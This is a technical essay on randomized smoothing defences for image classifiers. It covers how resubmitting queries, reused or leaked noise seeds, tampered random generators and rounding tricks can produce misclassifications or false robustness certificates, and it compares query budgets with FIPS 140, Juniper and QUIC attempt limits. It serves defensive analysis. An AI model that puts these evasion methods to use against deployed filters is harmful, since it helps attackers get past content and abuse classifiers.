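In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a noisier vote makes the defence stronger. They attacked smoothed classifiers on 200 randomly chosen ImageNet images with three published black-box attacks, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, in which the attacker sees only the returned labels. These attacks usually give good results within 1,000 queries. Maho and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 and measured how far each attack had to move an image to change its label.

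All three attacks needed larger changes when the classifier took fewer votes (10, 50 and 100 were compared). This happens because of binary search, the only tool the attacks share. The attacker starts with the original image and another image that gets a different label, queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. If the answers are reliable, repeating this soon leads to the decision boundary. But one wrong answer near the boundary sends the search into the wrong half, and later steps can't correct the error. With few votes, the search ends at widely scattered points.

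How much this matters depends on what the attack does next. HopSkipJump makes noisy copies of the point it has found and uses their labels to estimate the boundary's direction. If the point is off the boundary, all the copies may get the same label, and Maho and colleagues saw the attack crash for this reason. SurFree relies on the boundary being smooth. RayS uses binary search only to shrink a change that already works, and it was affected least.

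A randomized classifier also makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack, since the same image may fool it on one submission and fail on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example of level P as an altered image that has at least probability P of getting a different label from the one the smoothed classifier gives the original. With a majority vote over 11 noisy copies, level 0.8 requires the base classifier to err on about 62% of noisy copies, compared with 54% when the vote is over 101.

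In the experiments, raising the level from 0.5 to 0.8 hardly increased the change an attack needed. The test was stricter than the definition. To save queries, Maho and colleagues accepted an image at level 0.8 if 80% of the individual votes were wrong, instead of resubmitting it. A majority vote on such an image would almost never be right, so their finding that the level matters little is conservative.

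The two studies are compatible because their attackers use queries differently. An attacker who resubmits the same image needs only one wrong answer, and noisier votes produce one sooner. Noisier votes hinder an attacker who searches for the boundary, because that attacker relies on each answer to choose the next query. Cutting the votes from 100 to 10 on the 55–45 image raises the error per submission from 13.5% to 26%, which disrupts a binary search but raises the success rate of ten identical submissions from 76% to 95%. Maho and colleagues looked for images at level 0.5 or 0.8, while an attacker who repeats submissions can use an image at level 0.001 and submit it a thousand times.

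An attacker can also combine the two methods. Submitting each image five times and taking the most common label reduces the error on the 55–45 image from 13.5% to 2%, but uses five times as many queries. With a limit of 2,000 queries, the attacker could then search up to 400 distinct images and use any remaining queries to resubmit the best one. Maho and colleagues did not test this, and their attacks were also weak in that they needed changes at least 30 times the certified radii. Cohen and colleagues' own attack, which had full access to the model, often succeeded within twice the radius. The difference reflects how little information the three attacks got from 2,000 labels, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a safety margin.

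### Whether the randomness is worth having

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether random noise helps defend against a white-box attacker, one who has the model's parameters. They made a fixed-seed version of each of three randomized defences, then attacked both the randomized and fixed-seed versions on CIFAR-10 images with projected gradient descent. This method uses the model's gradient to push an image towards misclassification while keeping it within a set distance of the original.

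For smoothing, the two versions became equally robust once each prediction used about five noisy copies. The two versions of the second defence, which adds noise and then refines the image with a trained energy function that scores how natural an image looks, behaved almost identically. The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to denoise, before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The original DiffPure kept 88% accuracy under attack, compared with 67% for the fixed-seed version. Alternating between two sets of noise gave 83%, and rotating among three matched the original.

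Lucas and colleagues concluded from these results that the robustness comes from voting and denoising, which do not need randomness. They advised designers to avoid randomness wherever possible and, if they do use it, to have a deterministic version tested as well. They argued in part that randomness makes weak defences hard to recognise because it disrupts the black-box attacks testers would otherwise use. Maho and colleagues had observed a similar disruption.

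A deterministic defence also allows a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues searched grids of points in small one- to six-dimensional slices of the space around an image. On one deterministic defence already known to mislead gradient attacks, this search found 95% of the vulnerable images that any method found, while a single gradient attack found 63%.

For DiffPure, though, their claim that randomness contributes little has not held up well. Even in their own test, fixing the noise lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) trace later estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The original figure of 70.64% fell to about 46% with better attacks, and to 16.8% in a test that controlled the randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using exact gradients,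 also found DiffPure weaker than its designers claimed.

Liu and Wei divide measured robustness into two parts. The first remains when the noise is fixed. The second arises because the attacker prepares an image against some draws of the noise and the defence then uses a different one. In DiffPure, the second part is large because the noise affects the purified image about 170 times as much as a small alteration to the input does. This part protects against a single submission, but an attacker who can resubmit gets more draws and can keep trying until one is favourable. The later evidence therefore weakens Lucas and colleagues' explanation, but it gives an operator who faces repeated queries another reason to follow their advice.

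*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) adds a theoretical case for randomness. It treats attack and defence as a game and shows that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. The paper's method reached 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive attack, against 42% for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. These are average accuracies for a single attempt, so they don't determine accuracy under repeated attempts. After ten submissions of each image, the share labelled correctly every time would still be 55% if the classifier always got the same images right, but only 0.25% if it had a 55% chance on every image. An operator who wants to use such a defence therefore has to measure the probability for each image, as Lucas and colleagues did.

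### Tests since 2024

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 used older classifiers and small query budgets, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since made resubmission part of the test. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that evaluating a randomized defence only once understates what they call resubmit risk, and they evaluated each attacked image N times.

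Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, a paper they last revised in February 2026, corrected errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients and compared two ways of scoring. In the worst-case score, an attack succeeds if any of ten purified copies gets a wrong label. In the majority score, the defence combines the ten copies into one vote, and the attack has to win that vote. On 256 CIFAR-10 images, with each colour value changed by at most 8 brightness steps, the standard attack left these accuracies:

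| Defence | Worst of ten copies | Majority of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, a guided variant | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The gap shows how much a defence loses by accepting a single random result. The worst-case figures overstate the loss from submitting a finished image ten times, because the protocol draws new copies at each of up to 100 steps of the attack. The majority vote is also random, so an attacker can resubmit an image and hope for a different majority. Kassis and colleagues don't present voting as a sufficient defence. With a different attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity, they reduced the accuracy of the majority vote to between 0% and 3.13%.

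The choice of ten attempts came from login systems, which block a user after a few failures. Kassis and colleagues point out that filters for spam, phishing and child abuse material often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can retry without limit.

Two papers from 2026 concern classifiers that return confidence scores, which give an attacker more information than labels do. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that rescales a model's raw scores by a random factor. It tested an attacker who submitted each query 5 or 10 times and averaged the answers. Over 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 or 10,000 queries per image, this attacker succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomized defence and 70% against two others. The new defence still reduced the success rate by at least about 45%. A wider range of random factors forces the attacker to average over more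 repeats but does not put a limit on the attack.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a defence that alters the returned scores to mislead a search. It rejects a randomized version because an attacker can submit the same input until two different answers appear and then tell which is reliable. It gives the average number of submissions needed as five when the two answers are equally likely. The correct figure for independent draws is three, so the randomized version is slightly weaker than the paper's figure implies.

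### Storing the first answer

A system can draw fresh noise and still give consistent answers if it stores its first answer to each image and returns it whenever that image is resubmitted. It would normally look up the image by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact pixel values. The attacker then gets only one vote per image, and the chance of success on the 55–45 image stays at 13.5% after ten submissions. If the answers are certificates, resubmitting an image does not raise the chance of a false certificate, so the budget Q can count distinct images instead of queries.

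For this to work, the system has to store abstentions too, because otherwise the attacker can resubmit the image until the vote is clear. All accounts and servers have to share the store, or the attacker gets a new vote with each new account. Entries also have to last for the whole period of the claim, since an expired entry gives the attacker another vote. Storing answers also makes errors permanent. *ADS-C* (2026) accepts the same drawback in a defence against model copying. The defence always returns the same altered answer to the same input, so repeated queries reveal nothing further, but the inputs it gets wrong stay wrong. In a content filter, an attacker whose image gets a wrong label the first time can keep using that image.

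The store's main weakness is that it recognises only exact copies. If the attacker changes one colour value by one brightness step out of 255, the hash changes and the system draws new noise. This change moves the image by an ℓ₂ distance of only 0.004, which at σ = 0.5 can shift the wrong class's vote share by at most about 0.3 percentage points, from 45% to between 44.7% and 45.3%. An attacker who submits ten such copies therefore succeeds with a probability between about 72% and 80%, about the same as with ten exact repeats and no store. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so the attacker can make at least that many copies by changing one value, and more than eleven billion by changing two.

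An attacker who wants any wrong label and doesn't care which image gets it could do just as well with ten unrelated borderline images. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one success is again 76%. Recognising copies doesn't prevent this. The operator can reduce that chance only by lowering the error on each first vote or by limiting how many different images one attacker can submit.

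## Noise that is fixed, reused or predictable

Storing every answer requires a database that all servers share. An operator can make answers repeatable without one by drawing a single set of noise and adding it to every image. Reuse can also save time. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) propose a more careful way of sampling noise, which took 129 seconds per ImageNet image with new noise for each image but 8.67 seconds when all images shared one set. They point out that the certificates stay valid under reuse, although failures on different images are no longer independent. The certificates' validity holds for a test set chosen before the noise is drawn, but an attacker can choose images afterwards.

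### Where the proof for adaptive attackers breaks

Let e₁, …, eₙ be the fixed noise vectors. For an image x, the system runs the base classifier f on x + e₁, …, x + eₙ. Each vector defines a fixed classifier, so the system is a deterministic vote of n classifiers. For some images, this vote will give a misleading estimate of the true vote share. α limits the chance, over the draw of the noise, that any particular image is one of them, but not how many such images exist or how easily an attacker can find one.

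An attacker who has the model and the seed can search offline. Among images just below the certification threshold, about one in a thousand gets a false certificate at α = 0.001, so trying a few thousand should be enough to find one. The attacker can also adjust a single image step by step to gain more votes under the fixed noise, as in an ordinary evasion attack. Either way, the attacker needs only one query to submit the image that worked.

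The earlier proof for adaptive attackers requires noise that is independent of the record before query t. With a fixed set of noise samples, the noise is already part of that record. The probability that the next image gets a false certificate, conditional on the record, is therefore 0 or 1, and the bound of α no longer applies.

Keeping the seed secret does not repair the proof. The first image is still independent of the noise, but the attacker chooses the second image using the answer to the first, which depends on the noise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem when analysts keep testing new hypotheses on one dataset. Each test is reliable for a hypothesis fixed in advance, but the analyst chooses hypotheses using earlier results from the same data. Here the noise set corresponds to the dataset and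 each image to a hypothesis.

### What a bound for reused noise costs

A bound is still possible if the seed is secret, because answers reveal only a limited amount. Dwork and colleagues count the possible transcripts. Suppose the system only ever answers "accept" or "refuse". The attacker's first image is fixed, the second is one of two, the third one of four, and so on. Over Q queries the attacker's strategy can lead to at most 2^Q − 1 different images, all determined before the system draws the noise. Each has a chance of at most α of a false certificate, so

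P(at least one false certificate) ≤ (2^Q − 1)α.

The bound can still be useful because the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Take σ = 0.5, δ = 10⁻³ and 100,000 unanimous votes. The largest certifiable radius is about 1.6 for 100 queries and 0.75 for 10,000, compared with about 1.8 in both cases with fresh noise. Certifying a radius of 0.5 for a million queries would require about four million unanimous votes per image. The number of votes needed grows with the query budget itself, rather than with its logarithm as it does with fresh noise. A service that returns one of a thousand labels or an abstention needs even more votes, because it reveals about ten times as many bits per query.

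If the seed is public, the guarantee has to hold for every image at once. This is possible because the number of digital images is finite. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, and setting α to δ divided by this number covers them all. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 then takes about 4.8 million unanimous votes, or an hour and a half per image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. If the top class wins only 90% of the votes, it takes about 58 million votes and 18 hours. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the customary 100,000 votes are just enough if they are unanimous. The operator must draw the noise after training the model because the calculation treats f as fixed.

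Simple classifiers need far fewer votes. If f has a single flat decision boundary, moving the image shifts all the noisy copies along one line. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then shows that, with probability 99.9%, 100,000 fixed noise vectors overstate the vote share by at most 0.6 percentage points for every image. Dwork and colleagues state the general principle that choosing adaptively from a class of limited complexity makes no difference if the sample is large enough to be accurate for the whole class. Nobody has a comparably small bound for a deep network.

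Dwork and colleagues also offer two ways to reveal less. One counts transcripts in which one answer is rare. Suppose an accept-or-refuse service replaces its noise at the tenth refusal. A million queries can then lead to about 2.8 × 10⁵³ possible images instead of 2^1,000,000, and 100,000 unanimous votes can certify a radius of up to 1.5. But an attacker can cause ten refusals with ten bad images, and each new noise set needs its own share of δ. The other, Thresholdout, compares the secret sample with a public one and adds noise to its answers when the two disagree. Its theorem covers a million adaptive questions to within one percentage point at δ = 10⁻³, but requires about 340 million samples even with the smallest budget for disagreements. Evaluating that many noisy copies would take over four days per image, so using fresh noise needs far less computation.

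A different result applies when the attacker supplies the population the system samples from. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) describes an attacker who can see which items of a stream the system keeps. The attacker sends a larger item after each one kept and a smaller item after each one discarded, so the sample ends up containing only the smallest items. This works even against a very simple class of questions, and the necessary sample size depends on how many questions the class contains. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) restates the attack for two common sampling methods. The result matters to an operator who estimates the number of attacks by auditing a random sample of traffic, if users can tell which queries the operator has picked. It does not affect certificates, because attackers do not supply the noise in smoothing.

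### Four ways to supply the noise

The choice of noise determines what the budget Q has to count.

| Design | Exact repeat | Slightly changed image | What must stay secret | What the budget counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for each call | New vote, with a new risk of up to α | New vote, with a new risk of up to α | Future noise, until the image is fixed | Every run of CERTIFY |
| One global seed | Same answer | Same noise, so mostly the same votes | The seed, unless the bound covers all images | Distinct images, but with the 2^Q bound |
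| Noise derived from the image with a secret key | Same answer | New noise, unpredictable without the key | The key | Distinct images |
| Exact enumeration | Same answer | An exact new calculation | Nothing | Nothing, since no certificate depends on chance |

The proof is simplest for fresh noise, but it requires a base classifier without memory. Voráček and Hein give the example of a function that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards. A certificate computed during the first million calls would not describe the function's later behaviour.

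In the keyed design, the server hashes the image's pixel values with a secret key and uses the result to seed the noise generator. Without the key, nobody should be able to distinguish these seeds from random ones. The earlier proof then works for each distinct image, and the bound becomes Qα + ε, where ε is the attacker's chance of telling the keyed hash function from a random one. This has the same effect as storing the first answer for each image, including abstentions, but needs no storage. All servers need the same key, and they must hash the decoded pixels, or the attacker could get new noise by saving the same picture in another file format. Changing the key gives every image a new vote, which the operator has to count.

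If the key leaks, the attacker can test altered copies offline until one receives a false certificate. Every alteration changes all the noise, so the attacker cannot gradually improve an image against a known set of votes, as they could with a global seed. For an image just under the threshold, the search takes about 1/α tries, which is a thousand at α = 10⁻³ and a billion at α = 10⁻⁹, so lowering α gives some protection.

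### Trying every value of the noise

Exact enumeration avoids sampling error by running the base classifier on every possible value of the noise. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing has far too many possible noise values for this. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) made enumeration practical for the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

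1. For each colour value, which lies between 0 and 1, choose a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ (at least one half) sets the amount of noise. The threshold splits the range from 0 to 1 in two. Replace the colour value with the midpoint of the part that contains it, or with one half if the threshold is above 1.
2. Compare two images. At any one position, their replaced values differ only if the threshold falls between the original values. The chance of this is the difference between those values divided by 2λ.
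3. Add these chances over all positions. If the images are an ℓ₁ distance d apart, their noisy versions differ with probability at most d/(2λ), so no class's vote share can change by more than that.
4. The sum in step 3 is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another. It is therefore enough to draw one random number and add a fixed offset for each position, wrapping round at 2λ.
5. Since stored colour values have only 256 levels, only 2λ × 255 values of that one number matter. Run the base classifier on all of them.

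The vote shares are then exact. If the top class leads the runner-up by a vote share of g, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ₁ distance of λg. Levine and Feizi generate the offsets pseudorandomly and store the seed with the classifier. The guarantee holds for any offsets, so the seed can be public.

On CIFAR-10 at the largest noise level, the method ran the base classifier about 3,090 times and took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for sampling 100,000 noisy copies. It certified 36% of images correctly at an ℓ₁ radius of 4, compared with 27% for the best earlier method, whose certificates could each fail with probability up to 0.001.

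An operator whose claim uses the ℓ₂ norm gains little from this. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ₁ radius of 4 guarantees an ℓ₂ radius of only 0.07. Changing every colour value by one brightness step is already an ℓ₁ distance of 12. Levine and Feizi left the extension to other norms open.

An operator cannot simply use one random number for every pixel with ordinary added noise, because the smoothing guarantee can then fail. Take an image with two pixels and a base classifier that checks whether the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. If both pixels receive the same noise, it cancels out in the comparison. The images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) are 0.4 apart, so the smoothing theorem for ordinary added noise allows the vote share to change by at most 40 percentage points between them, but it falls from 100% to 0%.

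### Generators that produce the wrong noise

Fresh noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a long sequence of numbers from a short seed. An attacker who can guess the seed can predict the noise before choosing an image. If the seed is the clock time in milliseconds, an attacker who knows the second has only a thousand seeds to try. The generator may still pass statistical tests, because a sequence can look random and be easy to reproduce.

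The random numbers can also have the wrong distribution. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson tampered with the random number generator of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier so that the noise was not quite normally distributed. They certified 500 test images at α = 0.001 with 10,000 votes each, then compared the certified radii with those from the intact generator. In the strongest version of the attack, the radius more than doubled for 18% of the images on which both systems predicted the same class, and rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for another 10%. The classifier's accuracy changed too little to alert anyone.

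Radii were overstated by half or more for 28% of images. This is a better measure of the problem than the largest overstatement, a factor of 81. These settings cannot certify a radius above about 0.8, so the image with that overstatement had a radius of less than 0.01 before it was overstated.

NIST's standard randomness tests missed the subtler versions of the attack at the minimum recommended input length of 100 bits. Three of the 15 tests detected them reliably, but only on sequences longer than about 100,000 bits. One version also passed a normality test on 5,000 numbers. Running the NIST suite takes hours, so a service cannot repeat it for every query. The attack assumes access to the generator, which few attackers have, but Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a standard generator that contained a backdoor.

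### Rounding errors

Noise can fail to fully hide the original value even when no one has tampered with it. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each addition, so a noisy pixel can carry traces of the original. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that detects these traces. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the noisy value it started with. The two matched in essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies when the original value was 210/255, but in only about 46% when it was 0.

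With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the usual Clopper-Pearson calculation certified a radius of 1.9 around the input 210/255. The smoothed classifier assigns the other class to 0, which is only 0.82 away, so the certificate is false on practically every run. Lowering α to 10⁻¹² would still leave a certified radius of 1.7, and taking more votes would not correct the error either.

The same trick works on images. Voráček and Hein built a two-class classifier that received a certificate of radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image had a counterexample within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could add such a component to an ordinary network to pass an inspection on known test images.

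These classifiers were designed to fail. On ordinary networks, there was no substantial difference between standard smoothing and the corrected procedure. In one test, standard smoothing certified 60.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.0% for the corrected procedure. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter much for a normally trained model, but the usual proof does not cover it.

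The corrected procedure rounds noisy pixels to a fixed grid and samples the rounded values directly from random integers, assuming only a source of fair coin tosses. In the one-pixel example, it correctly certifies a radius of 0.6. With 64-bit integers, however, the chance that at least one value among 100,000 noisy ImageNet copies is inexact can reach about 4 × 10⁻⁶, far above the α = 10⁻⁹ needed for a million queries. Voráček and Hein's remedy is for the program to recognise the doubtful values and count the copies containing them as votes against the class it is trying to certify.

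### One flaw behind every certificate

The union bound adds up the risk of unlucky votes, one query at a time. A biased generator or a rounding fault affects every query together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let c be the probability that the system has such a flaw. The bound becomes

P(at least one false certificate) ≤ Qα + c.

With a million queries and α = 10⁻¹⁸, the first term, the number of queries times α, is 10⁻¹². If there is a one in 10,000 chance that someone has misconfigured the generator, the total is still about 10⁻⁴, so the claimed 10⁻¹² is wrong. Lowering α further does not reduce this risk, because samples from a misconfigured generator estimate the wrong vote share however small α is.

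Testing cannot show that c is close to 10⁻¹². Even if failures were independent, supporting that rate with 95% confidence would require about three trillion certificates without an error, which would take about ten million years at 110 seconds each. If every test uses the same faulty generator, more runs do not provide independent evidence. The testers would also have no exact answer to check each certificate against.

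An operator can still reduce c. Cryptographic generators typically combine a hardware source with a computed one, so the output becomes predictable only if both fail. Dahiya and colleagues warn that this is not enough for smoothing, because a later step turns the random bits into normal noise and can introduce its own error. They recommend also testing the finished noise, on samples of about 100,000 numbers. The operator can also run the noise through a classifier with a flat boundary, whose true vote share can be calculated from a formula, and compare the measured share with the calculated one. These checks can reveal a large bias, but they cannot support a figure as small as 10⁻¹². The security claim should therefore give Qα as a bound that assumes sound noise, and list the evidence for that assumption separately.

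## Attempt limits in validated cryptographic modules

The bound Qα is only useful if something limits Q. For more than twenty years, makers of cryptographic modules have published security arguments that combine the chance that one attempt succeeds with a limit on the number of attempts. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software, within a defined boundary, that performs encryption and holds the keys. FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for these modules, and NIST runs the programme that validates them. Above the lowest security level, a module must authenticate its operators, for example by asking for a password, and its maker must show that guessing is unlikely to work.

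### The two limits in FIPS 140

FIPS 140-2, issued in 2001, was the first version to attach numbers to this requirement. NIST quotes them in a comparison with the previous version. They apply at the upper three of the standard's four security levels:

- For each attempt, the chance that a random guess succeeds or that the module wrongly accepts someone must be less than one in 1,000,000.
- For all attempts within a one-minute period, that chance must be less than one in 100,000.

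The limits cover passwords, PINs, biometric devices and combinations of these. Together, the limits cap the rate of guessing. If a password only just meets the first limit, the module can allow at most ten guesses a minute. A stronger password allows a faster rate, and the maker decides how to enforce the cap.

Feedback during a login attempt must also not weaken the mechanism. If a module revealed which characters were correct, an attacker could find a ten-character password one character at a time. With 96 possible characters, that would take at most 960 guesses.

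FIPS 140-3, which took effect in 2019, relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, but lets NIST substitute its own annexes. NIST's substitute for the authentication annex, *CMVP Approved Authentication Mechanisms* (Schaffer, 2020), contains neither figure. Schaffer lists the methods permitted at each level, from a password at Level 2 to multi-factor cryptographic software or devices at Level 4. For detailed requirements, he says makers should follow SP 800-63B, NIST's authentication guidelines, and justify any departure. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), later retired, had already left the figures out of its authentication section and would have required makers only to describe the strength of their mechanism.

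In August 2021 NIST added guidance item E.A on how SP 800-63B applies to modules. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025) lists no change to E.A up to September 2025. The two figures are therefore safe to cite as FIPS 140-2 requirements. A maker seeking validation under FIPS 140-3 should take the required strength from the ISO standard and E.A, not from the old figures.

The 2009 draft also had a rule that the module itself must provide the required strength. The maker could not rely on written procedures, such as an instruction to choose long passwords. This rule suits query budgets well, because a limit that exists only in the terms of service also depends on users following it.

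### Juniper's calculation

Juniper Networks' *Understanding FIPS Authentication Methods* applies the FIPS 140-2 limits to Junos OS, the operating system of the company's network equipment. Passwords have at least ten characters from a set of 96, so there are at least 96¹⁰ of them, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁹. A single random guess succeeds with probability 1/96¹⁰, far below one in a million. (ASCII has only 95 printable characters, even counting the space, but the correction removes just a tenth of the passwords.)

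The limit for one minute depends on how many guesses fit into it.

1. The system imposes no delay for the first two failed attempts.
2. The third attempt brings a delay of 5 seconds, the fourth 10, the fifth 15, and so on.
3. Someone who stays connected can therefore make at most seven attempts in a minute.
4. The delays start again from zero with each new connection. An attacker does better by disconnecting after four failures and waiting for a new login prompt, which allows about 9.6 attempts a minute.
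5. Juniper rounds this down to nine, so the chance of success within a minute is 9/96¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The higher number comes from how the login program restarts after a disconnection, which is not part of the password rules. An analyst who looked only at the delays would have arrived at seven.

Juniper doesn't state how long the attacker waits for a new prompt, but its figures fit a wait of 20 seconds. The table assumes that guesses take no time and that the attacker disconnects as soon as the last one fails, skipping the delay that would follow.

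| Guesses before disconnecting | Seconds per cycle | Guesses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 35 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 50 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 70 | 6.0 |

Four guesses per connection is the best plan. But if a software update cut the wait between connections to one second, an attacker could make two guesses, disconnect before any delay and reach 120 guesses a minute, even with the same password rules and delays as before.

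Rounding down to nine is a mistake, though a harmless one here. The 9.6 figure is a long-run average, whereas the FIPS limit applies to a single minute. With the same timing, an attacker can finish twelve guesses within a minute: four by second 5, four more by second 30 and another four by second 55. A password that only just met the single-attempt limit would pass the one-minute test with nine guesses but fail it with twelve. A budget for a period must cover the most queries that can fit into any period of that length. Juniper's limit of seven also applies per terminal, so an attacker with several sessions open at once gets a multiple of it.

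None of this undermines Juniper's conclusion, because the passwords are long enough to make guessing impractical. With 96¹⁰ equally likely passwords, the system could allow more than 600 trillion guesses a minute and still meet the limit. For logins with a cryptographic key, Juniper assumes 56 million attempts a minute against 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so the chance of success is about 1.6 × 10⁻³¹ even without delays.

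The weak point is the assumption that passwords are random. People choose their own, and attackers try the common ones first. If one user in a thousand picked the same password, a single guess at a randomly chosen account would succeed one time in a thousand, even with 96¹⁰ possible passwords. NIST therefore has services reject passwords on a blocklist, which should be long enough to exclude those an attacker is likely to guess before reaching the attempt limit. A much longer list adds little security because the limit stops the attacker first, so a service that allows 100 guesses needs a far shorter list than one that allows five million.

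### What a one-minute limit allows in a year

A module could be exactly at the second limit, where an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any given minute. The table below shows how that chance adds up over longer periods. The last column uses Juniper's nine guesses a minute and assumes a random password.

| Period | Sum for a module at the limit | Sum for Juniper's password |
|---|---|---|
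| One minute | 0.001% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One day | 1.44% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Thirty days | 43% | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One year | 526% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A year has 525,600 minutes, so the sum for the module at the limit is about 5.3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this sum is not a useful upper bound.

Suppose a module has a million equally likely passwords and allows ten guesses a minute. An attacker who never repeats a guess is certain to get in within 100,000 minutes, or 69 days, unless someone changes the password first. Changing it often doesn't help much. Even with a new random password every minute, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of getting in at least once in a year.

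A rate limit controls how fast the risk accumulates, but a security claim covering a year also needs a limit on the total number of guesses. To keep the chance of success no higher than 0.1%, a module with a million possible passwords can accept at most 1,000 guesses in the year. At ten guesses a minute, an attacker uses these up in 100 minutes, after which the module has to refuse further attempts or require a new password.

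The alternative is to keep the rate and make each guess less likely to succeed. Juniper's 9.6 guesses a minute come to about five million a year. Keeping the total risk for the year below 0.1% then takes about five billion possible passwords, which five random characters from Juniper's set would provide. Multiplying the rate by the length of the period gives the total budget, Q, but the FIPS limits don't require this calculation.

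### Limits on the number of failures

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current edition of SP 800-63B, instead generally limit a service to allowing 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a one in 10,000 chance of success, whether the attacker makes them in a minute or over a year.

The limit covers only consecutive failures, which weakens it as a cap on total guesses. When the real user logs in, the count resets and the attacker can start again. An attacker who makes 99 guesses between the user's daily logins gets 36,135 guesses a year, which raises the chance of guessing a six-digit code to about 3.6%. The limit also lets an attacker lock the user out by deliberately failing 100 times.

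QUIC, the internet protocol that carries much of today's web traffic, counts the packets that fail its authentication check and never restarts the count within a connection. It encrypts each packet and adds a tag that only someone with the key should be able to produce. An attacker can send packets with made-up tags and hope that one passes. TLS, the older encryption protocol on which QUIC builds, closes the connection at the first failed check. QUIC ignores the bad packet and keeps the connection open, so an outsider cannot end a connection with one forged packet but can make many attempts.

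RFC 9001, the 2021 standard that defines QUIC's encryption, requires each side to count the packets that fail authentication and to close the connection when the count exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is 2⁵² failures for AES-GCM, the most common encryption method, and 2³⁶ for ChaCha20-Poly1305. At a million forged packets a second, an attacker would reach the lower limit in 19 hours and the higher one in about 143 years.

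The AES-GCM limit comes from solving α = δ/Q for Q. The designers wanted to keep the chance of a successful forgery below 2⁻⁵⁷ per connection. With the largest packets, each attempt succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁹, so the budget is 2⁵² attempts. Valid packets do not reset the count, nor does a key change during the connection. An attacker can open a new connection, as in Juniper's case, but each one adds at most 2⁻⁵⁷ to the chance of a forgery. Over a billion connections, the total is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

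### Applying the argument to a classifier

Almost the same argument applies to false certificates, with α in place of the chance of a correct guess. A classifier that certifies at α = 10⁻⁶ and accepts ten queries a minute has a yearly sum of 5.3, the same as the module at the FIPS limit. Keeping the year's risk below 0.1% at that rate requires an α of about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The classifier has an advantage over a password system because α holds even when the attacker chooses the input, whereas 1/96¹⁰ holds only if the user chose the password at random.

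Uncovered attempts have no such number. The nearest equivalent in authentication is a fingerprint or face reader, whose error rate is measured. Schaffer defines its false match rate as the proportion of "zero-effort impostor attempt samples" that the device wrongly accepts. These samples come from people who present their own finger or face without trying to imitate anyone. Schaffer lists the detection of presentation attacks, such as fake fingerprints, separately. A classifier's error rate on ordinary test images is also a zero-effort rate, so if it were put into the FIPS formula, the result would apply only to an attacker who makes no effort to fool the classifier.

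An attacker also learns more from failed attempts against a classifier than from wrong passwords. A wrong password rules out one possibility among 6.6 × 10¹⁹, so after five million failures the next guess is hardly more likely to succeed than the first. With a classifier, the attacker can use each answer to choose the next query. The black-box attacks of Maho and colleagues usually need 1,000 or so queries, which take less than two hours at nine a minute, so Juniper's delays would barely slow this attacker. A cap of 100 queries per image would be a real obstacle if the operator could enforce it.

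FIPS 140-2's feedback rule limits this kind of learning, and a module can comply by answering only yes or no. An operator can likewise withhold confidence scores and certified radii, but it cannot withhold the label, and those black-box attacks require only the label.

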